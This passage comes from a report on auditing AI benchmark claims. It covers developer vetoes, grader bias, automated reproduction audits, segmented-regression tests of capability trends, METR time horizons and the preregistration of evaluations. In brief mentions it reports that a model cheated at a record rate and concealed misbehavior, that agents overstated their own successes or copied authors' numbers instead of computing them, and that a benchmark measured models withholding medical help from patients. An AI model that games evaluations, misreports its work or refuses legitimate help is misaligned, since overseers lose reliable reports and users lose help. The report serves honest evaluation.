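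In return METR got access that ordinary users lack, including the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model and answers to questions about risk. Such access can make an evaluation more accurate. But if a developer can veto a report, whole evaluations can go unpublished, just as single runs can, and readers can't tell how many are missing. Nothing in METR's post suggests that this happened, and OpenAI approved a text that reports that the model cheated at a record rate and concealed misbehavior.

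Funding raises a separate problem. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. OpenAI owns them and has access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set. The arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's record score, and Epoch has acknowledged it should have been more open about it.

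Epoch kept the right to test any model and publish the result, and used it to publish a score for o3 far below its funder's headline figure. This is good evidence that the funder did not control what Epoch published, but a developer that can study most of the questions in advance still has an advantage. Epoch also disclosed that OpenRouter, a service that connects users to model hosts, paid for Epoch's experiments on its platform, and that Epoch kept editorial control.

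### Grading errors that point one way

A re-run also depends on an accurate grader, and high agreement with humans doesn't guarantee one. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of visual search in crowded images, human reviewers checked 1,800 automatically graded answers from six model runs. They agreed with the automatic grade on 1,736, or 96.4%. Of the 64 disagreements, the automatic grader had wrongly accepted 61 answers and wrongly rejected three.

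The automatic scores were 3.2 points too high on average, so the errors did not cancel out. If a developer used this grader and an auditor used human graders, their results would differ by nearly the four points in the GPQA example, even if both scored the same runs.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also compared automatic and human grading. It tested four AI agents on reproducing one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. The agents received each paper and whatever its authors had released. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, then traced each reported number back to the computation that produced it and decided whether the agent had succeeded. Three people graded the same runs, one person per run, without seeing the model's scores.

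Of 400 planned runs, 396 started. The automated auditor accepted 73 as successful reproductions, and its agreement with the human graders had an F1 score of 0.82. If a is the number of runs that both accept and d the number that only one accepts, then

F1 = 2a/(2a + d)

Salunkhe and colleagues give only the F1 score in their main text. If the humans also accepted 73 runs, an F1 of 0.82 means that they and the auditor both accepted 60 runs, and each accepted 13 that the other rejected. They would then agree on 93% of all runs, but the humans would reject about one in six of the runs the auditor accepted. Only one person graded each run, so the comparison can't show how often two humans would have disagreed.

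The auditor was still far more useful than the agents' own reports. Agents claimed success in 128 of the 359 runs with a readable verdict. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes where the auditor found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 where the auditor found 27. In nine runs, the agent's main failure was copying a number from the authors' files instead of computing it.

An agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence that the result is wrong. The best agent tested failed on 20 of the 34 papers (59%) whose authors had released the code, data and model weights. If all 34 results were sound, a failure by this agent could multiply the odds that a result is wrong by at most 1/0.59, or 1.7. If some were unsound, a failure would be somewhat stronger evidence. Claude, GPT and Gemini models might do better, but the researchers left them out because of the cost.

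In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or whether chance and different hardware were responsible, because no human repeated the work on the same machines.

### What automated audits miss

An audit can also look for faults in the benchmark before anyone tests a model on it. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and computing environment and asks it to find contradictions. They tested it on 50 biology tasks from BIXBench. Experts had already revised 17 of these tasks, and the researchers divided the revisions into 24 issues.

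Five models together found 20 of the 24 issues exactly (83.3%), or 23 counting partial matches. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 exactly (54.2%), with a wide 95% interval of about 35% to 72% because there were so few issues.

Using five models produced a long list to check, with 383 findings on the 50 tasks, including duplicates. Many didn't match the experts' revisions, but some of these may be real problems that the experts missed.

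In one task, the reference solution drops two biological samples, KL3 and WL3, before calculating the answer, although the instructions don't mention this. All five models flagged the omission, but the expert reviewers had missed it. A model attempting the task with all the data, as the instructions implied, could get a different answer and fail. The finding still lowers BenchGuard's measured agreement with the experts.

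Audits can contain silent imputation themselves. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented errors in their own *perturbation audit*, which edits benchmark questions and checks whether the score changes only when it should. One edit relabeled the answer options, but it saved the new labels in a field that the old software read and the new scoring software did not use when building questions. On two safety benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, every relabeled question reached the scorer unchanged. A check of the old software had put the share of unchanged questions at only 0.2% and 1.8%. The models would therefore have seemed unaffected by relabeling, although their questions still had the original labels.

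Two other errors filled in missing results:

- A script could read only 44% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA and counted the other 56% as wrong. Edits that changed how the model phrased its answers changed the score, even if the answers meant the same.
- On ToxiGen, a test of recognizing hateful text, the software needed the probabilities of two particular words but requested only the 50 most likely ones. When neither word was among them, it chose the more common label. Li and colleagues introduced this error while repairing an earlier one and found it only by inspecting the raw probabilities.

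They also found that older code had calculated uncertainty by resampling the original and edited questions separately, which breaks the pairing in the same way as treating two GPQA runs as independent.

This was one audit of two small models on five benchmarks, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a record of every error found, including the wrong result and how much the correction changed it. An auditor can also plant a known fault, for example by deleting ten failed runs from a copy of the logs, and check whether the audit detects it, though this tests only for faults that someone has thought of.

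### What a failed re-run shows about excluded runs

If an auditor follows the stated method and gets a score that differs from the published one by more than chance would explain, the developer may have excluded runs. It may also have used an unstated setting, a more lenient grader or a better hosting service.

The auditor's own logs can help narrow down why a re-run scored lower than the developer reported. Suppose the re-run of GPQA Diamond produced 158 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 timeouts. Counting the timeouts as failures gives 79.8%, while leaving them out gives 84.0%, which matches the developer's reported 84%. This is a good reason to ask the developer how it handled timeouts, but the match alone doesn't prove that it excluded them, because a better prompt that earned eight more correct answers would produce nearly the same score.

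Comparing results on several benchmarks is a stronger test. If the developer drops timeouts and the auditor counts them as failures, the gap between their scores should be close to the complete-case score multiplied by the share of runs that timed out. With a complete-case score of 80%, the gap should be about 4 points on a benchmark where 5% of runs time out and 16 points on one where 20% do. A gap of 4 points on both would suggest another cause. The predicted pattern wouldn't be conclusive, though, because a worse harness on the auditor's side can cause timeouts that the developer never had.

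A successful re-run doesn't rule out exclusions. Someone who repeated OpenAI's test of GPT-5 on the same 477 SWE-bench tasks would probably get close to 74.9% again, and would learn nothing about the 23 missing tasks. Similarly, if a model variant was chosen as the best of several, re-running it on the same questions will reproduce some of its luck, because questions that happened to suit it the first time will suit it again. An auditor has to start from the benchmark's full official task list to detect dropped tasks, and needs new questions of the same kind to detect a lucky variant.

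## Testing a reported trend for breaks and gaps

Re-running a benchmark checks one score at a time, but a claim such as "progress has doubled since 2024" can be wrong even if every score behind it is right, because it also depends on the choice of models, test version and start date. An auditor therefore has to test the trend itself, especially any *breakpoint*, the date when the slope or level of the series changes.

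The usual tool is a straight line with one bend, called a segmented regression:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the score, t the release date in years, and a the level at t = 0. The slope before the breakpoint τ is b. The factor multiplied by c is zero until τ and then grows by one each year, so c is the change in slope, and the slope after τ is b + c. The two parts meet at τ, so the model allows a bend but no jump. If the rate of progress never changed, c is zero.

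For a date fixed in advance, an auditor fits the model with and without the last term and compares the sums of squared errors, RSS₀ for the plain line and RSS(τ) for the bent one:

F(τ) = (RSS₀ − RSS(τ)) / (RSS(τ)/(n − 3))

With n models, a large F means that the bend removes more error than an arbitrary extra term would.

### Searching for the date

Analysts usually choose τ by trying every date and keeping the one that fits best. With so many dates to try, one is more likely to show a bend by chance, so an ordinary 5% test raises a false alarm far more than 5% of the time. For the 17 release dates in the Epoch AI analysis discussed below, the false-alarm rate is at most 23% according to Hotelling's tube formula, a standard bound that assumes independent, normally distributed errors.

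A *supremum test* corrects for the search. It takes the largest F over all candidate dates and compares it with the distribution of the largest F in series that have no break. The auditor can find that distribution by simulation:

1. Fit a plain straight line to the real series.
2. Generate several thousand artificial series along that line, with the same release dates and the same amount of noise.
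3. Run the whole search on each one and record its largest F.
4. Count how often it exceeds the F from the real data. That share is the corrected p-value.

The simulation has to include every step the analyst took, which often includes keeping only the models that set a record. A series of records violates the assumption of independent errors, because a lucky high score enters the series and also keeps out the next few models, so one model's error determines which other models appear. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.1 is missing from the records because it scored 150.25 a month after GPT-5 Pro scored 150.33. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.00) is missing because of Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.32), whose uncertainty interval runs from about 125 to 134. More frequent releases also create more chances for a lucky record, which can look like faster progress.

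A proper simulation would therefore generate scores for all the models, weak ones included, and pick out the records afterwards.

### A steady series that seems to accelerate

Suppose a developer releases nine models at equal intervals. The first series in this table shows their scores on one test. A straight line through all nine scores rises by 5 points per release, and allowing a bend at release 5 does not change the fit.

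| Series | Scores for releases 1 to 9 | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine models | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 50, 35, 70, 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Two weak models left out | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 50, –, 70, – | 5 | 10 |
| New test version from release 6 | 16, 20, 24, 28, 32, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 4.8 | 6.9 |

In the second series, the developer has not published releases 7 and 9. The remaining seven scores lie exactly on a bent line, and the rate of progress seems to have doubled. This can happen without anyone hiding results, because neither missing model set a record and an analyst who plots only records would drop them too.

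The doubling is an error if the scatter in scores is noise and releases 6 and 8 scored high by chance. If they really were that good, the best available model did improve faster, although the average release did not. A chart of record scores can support only the claim about the best model.

The cause is different in the third series. The models improve by exactly 5 points per release, from 20 to 60, but a fifth of the tasks in the old version are broken and impossible to pass, which lowers the first five scores by a fifth. The scores jump when the new version repairs those tasks. The trend model doesn't allow a jump, so the fit turns part of it into a steeper slope and shows a 45% acceleration. Adding a step at the date of the new version reduces the slopes to 4 before that date and 5 after it, and dividing the old scores by 0.8 makes the slopes equal.

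### Epoch AI's acceleration of April 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The analysis covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for a change in slope, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

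Epoch compared the bent line with a straight one using two measures that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. A lower score is better on both.

| Model | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Line with one bend | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The AIC difference corresponds to an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favor of the bend, and the BIC difference corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7. Epoch published the scores, and taking their running maximum gives 17 models and the same AIC values, so this part of the claim is reproducible.

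The evidence is weaker than those ratios suggest. With 17 points, the usual small-sample correction to AIC lowers the evidence ratio to between 2 and 4, depending on whether the noise variance counts as a parameter. If there were no bend, choosing by AIC would still select a bent line up to a third of the time on these dates, and choosing by BIC up to a sixth of the time. F at the best date is 10.0, which would give a p-value of 0.007 if the date had been fixed in advance. After correction for the search, the bound gives about 0.04, still assuming independent errors.

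The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled versions of the 17 records, and the better BIC in about 80%. The result therefore does not depend on a few points. But this does not test whether the bend arose by chance, because a chance bend would also appear in most of the resampled series. In its other resampling exercise, Epoch drew from the full dataset and identified the records again each time, which suits a series of records better. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

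With the date held at 8 April, deleting any single record leaves the ratio between 1.7 (without GPT-3.5) and 2.1 (without Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model). Deleting several old models together changes it much more. Without the three earliest, the early slope falls from 8.3 to 4.5 and the ratio rises to 3.6. Without all four from before 2023, the ratio is about 6. Epoch says that excluding the early data does not substantially change its conclusions. The bend does remain without those data, but its size changes substantially.

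The early slope is unstable because it rests on six models, four of them released within about three months. The values for these six models are also poorly measured. The interval for Megatron-Turing NLG runs from 94 to 127, and GPT-4's runs from 115 to 133. The fit still weights them the same as recent models.

### False alarms in the single-breakpoint method

Ho and colleagues had already tried a similar search in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. They fitted a line with one bend, estimated its date from the data, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor. To test this rule, they generated artificial benchmark scores from models whose rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months.

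Ho and colleagues then generated data with no acceleration. The method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the series. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. They call the method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation.

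On the real data they also found a bend in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 before it and 0.689 after it on their own scale. The ratio of 1.95 was just below their threshold of 2, so by their rule they had not detected an acceleration. Epoch's later result agrees with theirs, but this adds little evidence because the two analyses use largely the same benchmarks and many of the same models.

Progress may also speed up gradually rather than at a single bend, as Epoch AI acknowledges. In that case, a search for the best-fitting bend will still produce a date, usually somewhere in the middle, even though no sudden change happened then.

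Epoch AI addressed several of these problems in an April 2026 follow-up. It fitted eight shapes, including a straight line, a bent line, a quadratic and an exponential, and judged each by how well it predicted later models left out of the fit. It did this for four measures and four ways of selecting models. One of these ways interpolated scores between records, so that a burst of releases didn't count as faster progress. Epoch AI also dropped single observations or blocks of data to see whether a different shape would then predict best.

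Three of the four measures showed an acceleration: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Fitting separate lines to models with and without reasoning training gave the best predictions, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study could not establish a precise rate. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed none, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

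Predicting the results of unseen models is a much better test of a trend than fitting a bend to known results. Hindsight can still affect it, because the researchers knew about reasoning models when they chose the trend shapes. But the split between reasoning models and others follows from how developers built them, and nobody had to search for its date.

### METR's curve and the regularisation mistake

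METR's time horizons are harder to audit, because every point in the series comes from a fitted curve. METR gives a model's chance of completing a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a skilled human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch's index. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar tasks. The horizon at any other success rate p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

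Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also subtracted a penalty of β² from the quantity it was maximising. This technique, called regularisation, discourages extreme estimates, but here it was a mistake that made every curve slightly too flat. If a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 8 hours with β = 1 but 20 hours with β = 0.6, because the curve falls more slowly.

A flatter curve tends to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Strong models pass most of the available tasks, none of which is longer than 30 hours, so there are few failures on long tasks to constrain the far end of the curve. The mistake therefore made the trend steeper. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

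### Claude Opus 4.6 under other reasonable choices

METR then checked how much other choices mattered, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to passes | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
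| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, giving a model credit for tasks it failed lowers its score because of how the logistic curve is fitted. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten it. When METR changed those failures to passes, the curve fell more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The formula implies that β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

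The private-task check tests whether models might have seen the answers. About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, passed 0% to 50%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

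The adjustment for task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest estimates in a noisy list are more likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of models that pass those tasks. The 7 h 38 min figure comes from adding more noise, measuring its effect and extrapolating back to zero noise. METR cannot rule out that the true adjustment is zero.

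These alternatives mostly stay inside METR's published intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in both directions. They matter for the trend because they change the newest point most, and the last point in a series strongly affects the slope. The drop from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min is about three-quarters of a doubling, or about two months of progress at one doubling every 89 days.

### Three start dates and three doubling times

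The 89-day figure comes from METR's January 2026 update, which introduced a new set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time depends heavily on which models the trend line starts with.

| First models included | Old tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The three rows are nested fits, since each later start date only removes older models, and all three include the models from 2024 onward. If progress had been steady, the three figures would differ only by chance. They fall as the start date gets later in both columns, so the new tasks did not create the pattern, though they made it stronger. But starting a line in 2024 because recent progress looks fast means choosing τ after seeing the data, so it needs the same correction. METR gives no interval for the 2024 figure.

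All of these doubling times predate the correction of the regularisation mistake, but the mistake probably had little effect on them. At 89 days per doubling, horizons would have doubled about seven times between February 2024 and November 2025. Cutting a horizon by 20% removes about a third of one doubling. If the correction's cut grew steadily from nothing to 20% over that period, the doubling time would rise from 89 to about 93 days.

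### Known breaks from new test versions

When a test changes, the auditor already knows the date of a possible break, but still has to work out how much of the change in the series comes from the test.

Time Horizon 1.1 expanded METR's suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed humans on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. On the new suite, the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early points and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper, even if no model has changed. The doubling time calculated from just the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 is 172 days on the old suite and 151 on the new one.

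METR also changed the software that runs the tests. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran three models on those tasks with both the old and new software. o3's horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new, and the other two models' horizons each changed by only a minute. METR therefore attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. *Bridge models*, which are tested both before and after a change, are the best evidence an auditor can have about a known break.

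METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Of the other 19, some were no longer available, the oldest would have needed major changes to the software, and others had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. METR inserted the old estimates for pre-2023 models into the new series. The 197-day figure therefore combines two test versions, and it closely matches the old 196 days partly because both use the same pre-2023 estimates.

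FrontierMath had a larger break in June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected the benchmark's faulty problems. Epoch's index converts a score of 45% on the old version to 79% on the corrected one, so a chart that joined the two versions without a label could show that rise for a model that had not improved. Adding a step to the trend at the version date would account for the change if all scores had shifted equally. But the faulty problems reduced high scores by more points than low ones, so the auditor has to rescale the old scores or use only models tested on the corrected version.

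METR's series has since changed again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) released new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone who joins the new points to those from January should treat November 2026 as a known break.

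### Looking for missing models

An auditor can check a series for gaps in four steps:

1. List every model that the developers released in the period, from their announcements and not from the chart, and add any unreleased models that they have mentioned.
2. Mark each model as measured, estimated or absent, with the reason for its absence if anyone has given one.
3. Give each absent model the lowest and highest score it could plausibly have had, and refit the line for every combination.
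4. Leave out one model at a time, work out the records again if the series uses them, and refit.

In the constructed series, the auditor would find releases 7 and 9 missing. If the auditor assumes that neither scored below 30 or beat the record at the time, release 7 must have scored between 30 and 50, and release 9 between 30 and 70. Within these bounds, the change in slope at release 5 ranges from −6.1 to +3.6, so progress could have slowed or accelerated, but the slope could not have changed by the +5 in the published series.

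Leaving out one model at a time would not have revealed this. The seven published scores lie exactly on the bent line, so the slope still doubles whichever one the auditor removes. That step finds models with too much influence. The auditor can find missing models only by checking the list of releases.

Both problems arise in the debate over whether progress sped up again after October 2025. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The assessment covers several unreleased Anthropic models.

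In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. He says that adding the recent internal models rules out that reading and raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Leaving out the internal models had hidden an acceleration, the opposite of the effect in the constructed example.

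Outsiders cannot yet check this fully. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. An auditor with access should check how the analysis dates unreleased models. If it dates them by the end of training but dates released models by public release, the newest points move earlier and the line becomes steeper. Moving the last point from month 12 to month 10 would raise the slope after the break by 20%.

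### What caused the bend

A significant bend can result from real progress, a change of method, or selection, and the regression doesn't show which. Each explanation implies something different about data outside the original series.

| Cause | What an auditor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Real progress | The bend also appears on other tests with unchanged versions, and the steeper line predicts later models |
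| Change of method | The bend falls on the date of a new test, harness or fitting rule, and models tested both ways show the same shift |
| Selection | The bend shrinks or disappears when absent models return to the series or the analyst stops using only records |

The evidence suggests that the 2024 acceleration reflects real progress on the kinds of tasks these measures cover. Epoch's follow-up found the acceleration on three measures, under four ways of selecting models, and in predictions of later releases. No single change of test version explains the acceleration on all three measures. Its size and exact date remain uncertain, and the measures are not fully independent because many of the same models appear in all of them.

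They also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can train models directly on that feedback. The choice of tasks can therefore introduce selection bias even if no model is missing. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic grading biases benchmarks toward clear-cut tasks. He reports that the length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. However, four months is a short period, and OpenAI's internal tasks differ from METR's in more ways than grading. A stronger comparison would follow the same models on both kinds of task for several years.

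## Preregistration and complete run logs

Readers of a finished evaluation usually can't tell whether the evaluator chose the models, tasks and exclusion rule before or after seeing the scores. Nießl and colleagues make this point about benchmark studies, and suspect that researchers often choose afterwards. *Preregistration* means publishing a plan before the first run. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public site that records the time, follow the plan as closely as they can, and report any departures. In a stricter version, the *registered report*, reviewers judge the plan before any results exist, so the outcome can't influence the decision to publish.

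An auditor needs both the evaluator's plan, which lists the intended runs, and the *run log*, which lists the runs that took place, including those that crashed. With both, the auditor can find out whether a run is missing and whether the evaluator decided in advance how to treat it.

### A specimen plan for 500 tasks

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides a useful template to start from, designed for studies that use language models to label data. Researchers using the template define an invalid output, state how they will handle one, and set the failure rate at which they will abandon a model. In their own study, Thomas and colleagues reran each invalid output once with the same settings and dropped it if it failed again. They discarded a model's results if more than half of its outputs were invalid.

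A plan for a coding benchmark with 500 tasks could look like this:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Model | One dated version; the harness stops if the provider returns a different identifier |
| Tasks | All 500 on the official list, with the release number |
| Attempts | Four per task, or 2,000 planned runs |
| Budget | One hour and two million tokens per run, at the highest reasoning effort |
| Stopping rule | Stop when every planned run has ended; nobody sees a score before then |
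| Unrunnable tasks | Only those whose reference solution fails three times on the evaluator's machines before any model attempts them |
| Hosting errors | Restart once, for a fixed list of error codes; after a second error the run is missing |
| Timeouts, refusals, empty answers | Failures, with a separate count of each |
| Runs flagged as cheating | Failures; a second score counts them as passes |
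| Primary score | Passes divided by 2,000 |
| Too many gaps | If over 5% of runs are missing, publish only the upper and lower bounds |
| Publication | Score and log within 30 days, whatever the result |

Suppose 23 tasks cannot be run, the same number OpenAI left out when it launched GPT-5. That removes 92 of the 2,000 runs (4.6%). If the model passes 1,440 of the remaining 1,908 runs, the evaluator names the 23 tasks and publishes three figures. The primary score is 72.0%, which keeps all 2,000 runs in the denominator. The upper bound is 76.6%, which counts the 92 missing runs as passes. The score on the 477 working tasks alone is 75.5%.

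In a test for dangerous capabilities, the plan should make the upper bound the primary score and set a different rule for timeouts and refusals.

### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have registered trials for much longer, and their results did change. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

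None of the earlier trials were registered before publication and all of the later ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked some of the other explanations. Trials compared the treatment with a placebo about equally often in both periods (60% and 64%), so tougher comparisons don't explain the drop. Industry support was common after 2000, but if anything it would have favored positive results. However, fewer new heart drugs were being approved by then, and better standard care may have left less room for a new drug to improve outcomes.

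The main outcomes also changed. According to the descriptions in the paper's tables, about half of the early trials used a marker such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the later ones. Markers are easier to shift than death rates. This can't fully explain the drop, though, because among trials whose main outcome was death or a clinical event, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

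The best evidence that registration had an effect is that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome at the end, they could have claimed success in about half of the trials, close to the earlier rate.

Registered reports show a similar contrast. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a sample in which 56% of the main results in 71 registered reports were negative, compared with 4% in 152 ordinary articles from the same journals. Some of that difference could come from researchers choosing this format for ideas they expect to fail. *Registered reports*, a study of parapsychology papers, found that 8.4% of tests were significant in registered reports and 28.4% in the other papers. If extrasensory perception does not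 exist, about 5% should be significant by chance.

Registration doesn't ensure that researchers keep to the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Of the 97 main outcomes the trials had declared in advance, 76% appeared as main outcomes in the published articles. Researchers had also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The team sent the journals letters about 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

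*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 comparisons of registrations with publications and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies have a mismatch in a main outcome. Many of the comparisons did not record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so the share of undisclosed switches is probably lower. The review also mentions a trial in which journals sent peer reviewers the registration details, but this did not reduce mismatches.

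Someone therefore has to compare the plan with the result. In medicine, this took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. It could be much faster for an AI evaluation if the plan were stored as structured text that a program can compare with the log. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) already stores its plans this way.

### Preregistered AI evaluations

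There is much less evidence from machine learning. Reviewers at a 2020 NeurIPS workshop and its successor assessed experimental plans before results existed. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer drafted registration questions for studies of language technology in *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021). The evaluations described below all date from 2026, and none produced a developer's launch score.

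The most instructive example is *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a medical safety benchmark that tested whether six models withhold information from patients that they would give to doctors. In 22 pairs of scenarios, a patient asks about a case in one version and a doctor asks about the same case in the other. A grader scores what each answer leaves out, from 0 for a workable answer to 4 for complete refusal to engage. If the patient's score minus the doctor's is positive, the patient got less help.

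GPT-5.2 returned no text in 73 of 220 runs with a doctor's question, and in none of the 220 with a patient's question. Nearly all the blank responses had used the full 2,048-token allowance. In the graded sample, scoring blanks as 4 gives a gap of −0.52, so the model seems to help patients more than doctors. Excluding the blanks reverses the result, to +0.41. The preregistered plan said to exclude them, so readers know that Gringras didn't choose the rule after seeing how it affected the result.

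Excluding the blanks may still be wrong for some purposes. They were heavily concentrated on one side of the comparison, and a doctor using the model with those settings would have received no response a third of the time. Gringras reports both figures, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

Another hypothesis was that each model's omissions exceeded a set level. The registered plan called for excluding blanks and averaging by scenario, but in the published analysis Gringras counted blanks as 4 and analyzed single responses. All six models exceed the level in that analysis. With the registered method, however, GPT-5.2's excess is not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

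A table lists this departure from the registered plan and several others. Gringras used 540 pilot scores that the plan had ruled out, and graded only 245 of the 3,600 main-run responses with the detailed method promised for all of them. A planned check of that method against physicians never took place. Readers can judge these choices only because they can compare them with the registered plan.

Despite the plan, only the omission scores survive for those 245 responses, so nobody can recompute the results that used the other grades. The released score file also had scores for later responses in place of five blank pilot records. The published analyses use the original records, and Gringras discloses the replacement.

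Other studies from 2026 dealt with narrower problems:

- *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) registered after its researchers had seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks, and stated this in the registration.
- *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) lists three training runs from before the date of its plan separately from ten that came later.
- *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) checks the model identifier after every request and aborts if it has changed.
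- *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) has the strictest rule for departures. A single one reduces every claim in the study to "descriptive only", and after one occurred, the paper gave no verdicts for that study.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

An evaluator can run an existing language model at any time, so they could try 20 prompts, find the best one and then "preregister" it. A drug trial doesn't have this problem because its data don't exist when the researchers register it. Thomas and colleagues suggest registering the plan together with a rule for choosing a future model, then running the evaluation on the first eligible release.

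Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models compared the calories in two days of food diaries, and the second day should have come out lower about half the time. They counted a setup as "hacked" if a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. Of 44 such cases, 32 (73%) disappeared with the next model. In the other task, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, and 17 of 23 false findings disappeared.

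The diary result is less impressive than it looks. A model guessing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of hacks would disappear by chance. Removing lucky results is still worthwhile, but testing the same model on new diaries would also remove them. In the researchers' preregistered test, six of seven hacks failed on the next model, but seven is too small a sample to give a precise rate.

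Developers can't get the same protection by registering a plan for their own next model, because they can test early versions before anyone else knows the model exists. The method suits outside evaluators who have no early access. Readers need the run log to check whether a developer tested the model before registering the plan.

### What a run log contains

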